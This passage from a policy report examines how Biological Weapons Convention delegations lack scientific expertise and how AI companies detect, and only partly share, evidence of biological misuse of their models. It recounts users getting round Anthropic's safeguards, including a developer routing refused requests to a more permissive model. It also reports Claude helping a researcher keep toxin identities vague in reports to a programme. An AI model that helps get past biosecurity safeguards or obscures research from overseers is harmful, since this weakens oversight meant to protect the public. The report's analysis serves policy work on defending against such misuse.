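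Better tools can replace some of the missing expertise. At one of the August briefings, the World Health Organization presented a platform that guides officials through a review of how their country supervises biological research, then gives a risk score and suggests priorities. UNIDIR describes it as a way for states to find gaps themselves. A ministry with no biosecurity specialist could at least start with it, but someone would still have to judge whether the answers are right.

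### Scientists in the foreign ministry

Some foreign ministries employ a chief science adviser. The United States created such a post in 2000, Britain in 2009 and Japan in 2015. An adviser in the capital can help write diplomats' instructions and work on the BWC, autonomous weapons and the UN's AI panel at the same time. This suits small countries, which cannot send a scientist to every forum. But one adviser may have to cover subjects from climate to cybersecurity, and will seldom be available when a delegate in Geneva has ten minutes to decide whether to accept a paragraph.

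Dan Hanfling, a professor of emergency medicine, and Adam Tewell, a doctoral student in public administration, propose in the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* (2026) that governments systematically include experts in biology, biotechnology and emerging risks in their diplomatic and security work. They argue that enough institutions already exist and that the problem is getting them to work together. They also expect experts who know one another to share information sooner when an outbreak or attack occurs.

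Larger delegations already do much of this. In August 2025 Britain brought three people from its defence laboratory, Switzerland two from its laboratory at Spiez, and the United States an adviser from one of its national laboratories. Kenya's 11 people included officials responsible for plant health and veterinary research, and a university lecturer in biochemistry or a related field. The proposal would therefore mainly affect governments that cannot afford it, but Hanfling and Tewell do not say how many experts are needed, what they would cost or who would pay. A country with only a few virologists might also prefer to keep them in its hospitals. Hanfling and Tewell write mostly about emergencies, for which their argument is stronger than it is for two weeks of negotiation over a text.

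Non-governmental organisations offer some of the technical help that delegations lack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that many BWC delegations have limited personnel and resources, and suggests that such organisations can put technical questions into terms that delegations can act on. They can do this, often for free. But many of them are based in rich countries and promote policies of their own, such as DNA screening. A delegate with no scientist at home to consult cannot easily tell which parts of their advice are explanation and which are advocacy.

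### Expertise and political will

The main objection to all these schemes is that well-staffed delegations have caused much of the delay. In August 2025, five of Russia's 12 delegates came from health and veterinary agencies, and four of Iran's seven came from institutes for genetic engineering, vaccines and animal health. Few delegations had as many specialists, yet Russia and Iran were the two main objectors to the draft report. According to CBW Events, a Russian delegate in February 2026 called the discussion a "first reading" of a text that the group had been working on for months, a description Meyer firmly rejected. The American delegation, which also had several scientists in 2025, raised some objections that no other delegation shared.

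Governments disagree about sanctions, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting because their interests differ. More specialists would not have settled these subjects, which Meyer postponed in August.

More staff might make agreement harder. A government with one delegate tends to accept what others have worked out, whereas one with five can find something to object to in every meeting. But Spain would have objected to the wording on gender earlier, while the small group was still drafting, if it had had someone there.

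The record of the talks gives more reason to invest in procedural skill. In February delegations had to decide how quickly the science body could convene a temporary working group. An earlier proposal had provided for an "emergency meeting", which would have led to an argument over what counts as an emergency. Delegations settled on 60 days' notice, which the group's members can shorten if they all agree. Husham Ahmed of Pakistan repeatedly gathered diplomats in small groups and came back with wording that the plenary could adopt. He has followed the subject long enough to know what each side can accept, which a one-week course cannot teach. Governments could keep such people in Geneva longer, or let them overlap with their successors for one session.

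Scientific knowledge affects the quality of an agreement more than the chances of reaching one. Delegates can agree on a declaration form with the wrong questions, or on an equipment list that is already out of date. If they do this in 2027, officials in 189 countries may have to work with the result until the next Review Conference in 2032.

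## What AI companies and a few governments know and others do not

AI companies have the best evidence on how often people ask AI models for help with biological weapons and how useful the answers are. They share some of it with a few governments and publish less. Without this evidence, even a delegation of a dozen scientists could not answer either question.

### Who holds the evidence

Before releasing a model, companies test how much it could help someone make a weapon. After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can watch how people use it. Software called a classifier scans conversations and blocks those that look dangerous, and investigators study the accounts behind them. Academics can run their own tests, as Hong and colleagues did with novices, but only the company can see what its customers ask.

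OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American testing institute examine their major new models before release, and Britain's institute has similar arrangements. AlterNet quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, as saying the American institute was built to do quick, voluntary tests, including for biological risk. Both countries also have intelligence services that follow foreign weapons programmes, while most BWC members have nothing comparable.

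The companies also lack some information. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, combining a general AI system with a specialised biology tool may create abilities that testers miss when they examine each one separately. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor what people do with their copies, and nobody can count the people who misuse them. Outsiders can, however, test such a model without the company's permission. Tech Policy Press cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Any government with enough skilled staff could repeat that test.

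### The cases published in September 2026

In September 2026 two companies described attempts at misuse they had found on their own services. According to NTI, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes one biological case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five, in much more detail. Anthropic believed that no company had published such evidence before, although Google's report came out at about the same time.

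| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's model Claude did | Whether safeguards stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, at a military institute | Edited research papers and wrote code for the platform the scientists used | They blocked the grant application, but the editing got through |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | They kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
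| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Animal venoms, mainly as a source of medicines | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Mostly not |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Helped with the designs and with progress reports | Mostly not |

None of these cases shows that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. It sees the cases as evidence that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" use its models for dual-use research and routinely bypass its controls. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, went further, calling the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times'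 *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The more cautious reading fits the evidence better. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The users in the five cases hid their locations, but any scientist in their countries would have to do that to use Claude at all, because Anthropic does not offer its service there. The last case is harder to explain innocently, because the researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in reports to the programme, though scientists sometimes hide the details of unpublished work from rivals.

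Anthropic could also see only part of what happened. In the first case, the platform's developer took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other affected companies, but the developer was back within days. To find out how much AI helped those scientists overall, someone would have to combine the records of at least two competitors.

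*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based partly on accounts from current and former employees of AI companies. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later read the conversations judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but reportedly did not notify the authorities, and told the newspaper that it notifies them when a threat is credible. The public learned of this from journalists a year later, after two more sessions of the BWC working group.

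### What it means for a model to cross a threshold

The leading companies also announce when a model reaches one of their safety thresholds for biology.

| Company and level | Help that counts | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for people with basic training to make known biological or chemical threats | GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 treated as reaching it |
| Anthropic, lower level | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Claude Mythos Preview "likely" reached it; Claude Opus 5.5 treated as reaching it |
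| Anthropic, higher level | Help with novel weapons | Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach it |

The OpenAI ratings come from The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The judgement on Mythos Preview comes from *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) covers Opus 5.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported the verdict on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed with it but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

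In these announcements, a model that "reaches" a threshold may be one whose developer could not show that it was safe. OpenAI said it gave GPT-5 its "High" rating as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic likewise says it can no longer rule out that its newest models would help skilled users with dangerous research. This uncertainty is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of danger than a delegate could easily take it to be.

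The two companies' lower levels look similar, but outsiders cannot tell whether "meaningful" help at one company would count as "significant" at the other. Anthropic devotes a chapter of one of its risk reports to the lower level, including its reasoning about current models and safeguards. Other developers have published much less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Some companies have since let outside evaluators see more of their work, but on terms the companies negotiate.

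### Why the evidence does not reach 189 states

AI companies have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. Their records include customers' private conversations, details of how the safeguards work, and evidence of embarrassing failures that could lead to lawsuits. A drug company might stop using a model if it thought foreign diplomats would hear about its research.

Governments that receive such information often make it more secret. An intelligence agency may be able to connect a suspicious account with a laboratory it already watches, but disclosing the connection would reveal how it watches the laboratory. Even close allies need special agreements to share this material, and governments cannot share it at a treaty meeting attended by interns and visiting academics.

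The details could also help an attacker by showing which questions a model answered well and how users got past its safeguards. The BWC makes this problem worse because almost every country belongs to it. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) lists Russia and North Korea as countries known to have offensive biological programmes. Both are members, so anything a company told the whole membership would reach them too.

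These reasons justify withholding much of the information, but not all of it. Negotiators mostly need to know how many serious attempts companies find, what sort of people make them, whether the safeguards worked and how much the model contributed. Anthropic answered several of these questions for its five cases without publishing a method. If the other large developers did the same every year, using the same categories, negotiators could at least see whether the problem was growing.

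A company that wanted to inform the BWC would also have trouble finding the right person to tell, because the secretariat has no mandate to investigate reports of misuse and the proposed science body does not exist yet.

### Taking claims on trust

Most delegates therefore have to rely on what companies or rival governments tell them, and they have reasons to doubt both. A company may exaggerate the danger to make its product look powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. The National (2026) reported that after Anthropic published its cases, an anonymous social media user complained that the company says things "that cannot be verified". A delegate from a country without a testing institute can do little more than that user to check the company's claims.

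Diplomats also remember that in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, whom the Americans knew mainly through German reports of his interviews. The laboratories did not exist, and the defector later admitted that he had lied. The United States now accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. Delegates cannot examine the evidence for this accusation, just as the Council could not examine the evidence about Iraq in 2003.

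Anthropic withheld the countries and institutions in its cases, partly because naming the scientists could expose them to harm, although the same report named the countries of users who worked on missiles and drones. Withholding this information is fair to scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but a BWC member cannot ask another for an explanation under Article V without knowing which member to ask. The authorities that Anthropic informed may know, and they can decide whether to raise the matter, keep it quiet or save it for a dispute.

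The evidence is also relevant to the old argument over access to biology. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot separate good research from bad, and that companies should offer their models' most powerful biological abilities only to verified users and institutions. Developing countries could easily see this as a new export control, run by private companies and based on evidence that those countries are not allowed to examine. Trusted-access schemes would be easier to defend if a university in Kampala or Havana could apply and, if refused, learn why and appeal.

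### What a rival believes

Governments that knew more about AI models might still not know what other governments intend. Nathan Paxton of NTI argues that a state's decision to seek biological weapons depends on its wider strategy, including its security and prestige, and that the tools its scientists use reveal almost nothing about that decision. Anthropic tried to judge intent from both the technical content of the work and its context, such as the user's country and institution. This is reasonable, but it means that the same experiment looks more suspicious when a rival country's laboratory does it than when a friendly country's laboratory does.

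Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on how they interpret ambiguous signals than on the facts, and tend to assume the worst of a rival. Prominent Americans want to keep China from benefiting from American advances in AI, while others say that AI might end humanity. Paxton thinks that China could see its exclusion as a threat, whatever the US government says. China might then suspect the United States of wanting biological weapons too, because suspicion in one area spreads to others. If China took defensive steps, Americans might see them as preparations for an attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can begin even if neither side has a working weapon.

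Paxton offers no evidence that China has changed its view of American intentions, so this is a warning about what might happen. Soviet history gives the warning some support. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before defecting in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it had ended. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme in the 1970s. Soviet institutions also had other motives, and fear of the Americans may partly have been an excuse.

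If Paxton is right, how companies publish their findings matters as much as how much they publish. A report that describes dangerous research in unnamed hostile countries leaves readers free to guess which ones. It would do less harm if it also included how much similar research goes on in friendly countries, but Anthropic's 30-day search covered only institutions in hostile ones.

### Ways to share more

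An independent panel of experts could examine confidential records and publish only general findings. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976, in which pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no right to demand records, though its independence would help it play a similar role. Its members serve independently "of any government, company or institution", according to United Nations (2026). The BWC's proposed science body would have an additional difficulty, because governments would nominate its permanent members, and a company would hesitate to show its records to an expert chosen by a government under suspicion. Readers would still have to trust either panel's findings, but that is easier than trusting a company that sells the product.

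**Confidential briefings** can contain more detail than public reports, and they sometimes change minds. According to one speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the Trump administration began to take AI risks more seriously after Anthropic briefed it on the abilities of its Mythos model. But governments need staff to receive these briefings. The Atlantic Council, citing *The Washington Post*, notes that the White House had up to 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration but at times has since had nobody working only on that.

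Briefings for a few governments also make the others more suspicious. In February 2008 the chief inspector of the International Atomic Energy Agency showed diplomats in Vienna material that governments had supplied about suspected nuclear weapons work in Iran. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not have the copies it needed to answer them. Briefings open to all members avoid this problem, but they cannot include secret material. UNIDIR and the BWC secretariat already organise open briefings, including the online session announced in UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026).

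If companies and institutes measured biological ability in the same way, a delegate could compare their results without seeing the test questions. At an NTI and RAND meeting during the 2025 Paris summit, participants wanted technical experts to agree on which AI abilities pose an unacceptable biological risk, and then to win political support for those limits. The institutes could publish the categories, the scoring rules and the level of help that each result represents, but keep the questions secret, because attackers could use them and developers might train their models on the answers. This would take few resources and would give terms such as "High" and "significant" a common meaning, but it would not show what users actually do.

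### Companies at treaty meetings

AI companies could also bring their evidence to Geneva themselves, and already do to a small extent. In 2025, alongside the working group's meeting, NTI held an event on what governments, private industry and civil society could do about AI and biology (programme in NTI's *A Call to Action*, 2025). A year later, employees of three AI developers briefed delegates. Neither event gave the companies a role in the negotiations.

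Lewis would not go further. He warns against a "Davos-style format", named after the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland, in which company heads sit as equals with states. He fears it would turn negotiations into seminars. There are better reasons to oppose this format. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, a company cannot take on a state's duties under a treaty, and the companies have products to sell. In July 2026, for example, Google DeepMind launched a programme to help governments detect and respond to biological threats, days after its head, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body for advanced AI (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Both may be good ideas, but a company that describes the danger, supplies the remedy and helps to write the standard has too many roles.

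AI companies can supply evidence for an international agreement without having a say in its text, much as an expert witness testifies without deciding the verdict. The usual argument for giving them a say is that only they have the data. This is true of misuse, since nobody else can see what users of a closed model ask. It is less true of what the models can do, which government institutes and academics can also test.

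Chemical manufacturers did roughly this before the Chemical Weapons Convention. They met governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and some let officials hold practice inspections at their plants. Governments learned what inspectors could check without exposing trade secrets, but still made the decisions themselves. But industry does not always help. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against routine visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States later rejected the protocol.

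Delegates could ask AI companies for the same kind of practical help. For instance, a company could walk them through an invented case of misuse, from the first blocked request to a warning that reaches a foreign government, and show them where the information stops. It would not have to reveal real customers or dangerous details. Russia objects to letting observers speak at formal BWC meetings, so for now the exercise would have to be held at lunchtime, outside the formal sessions.
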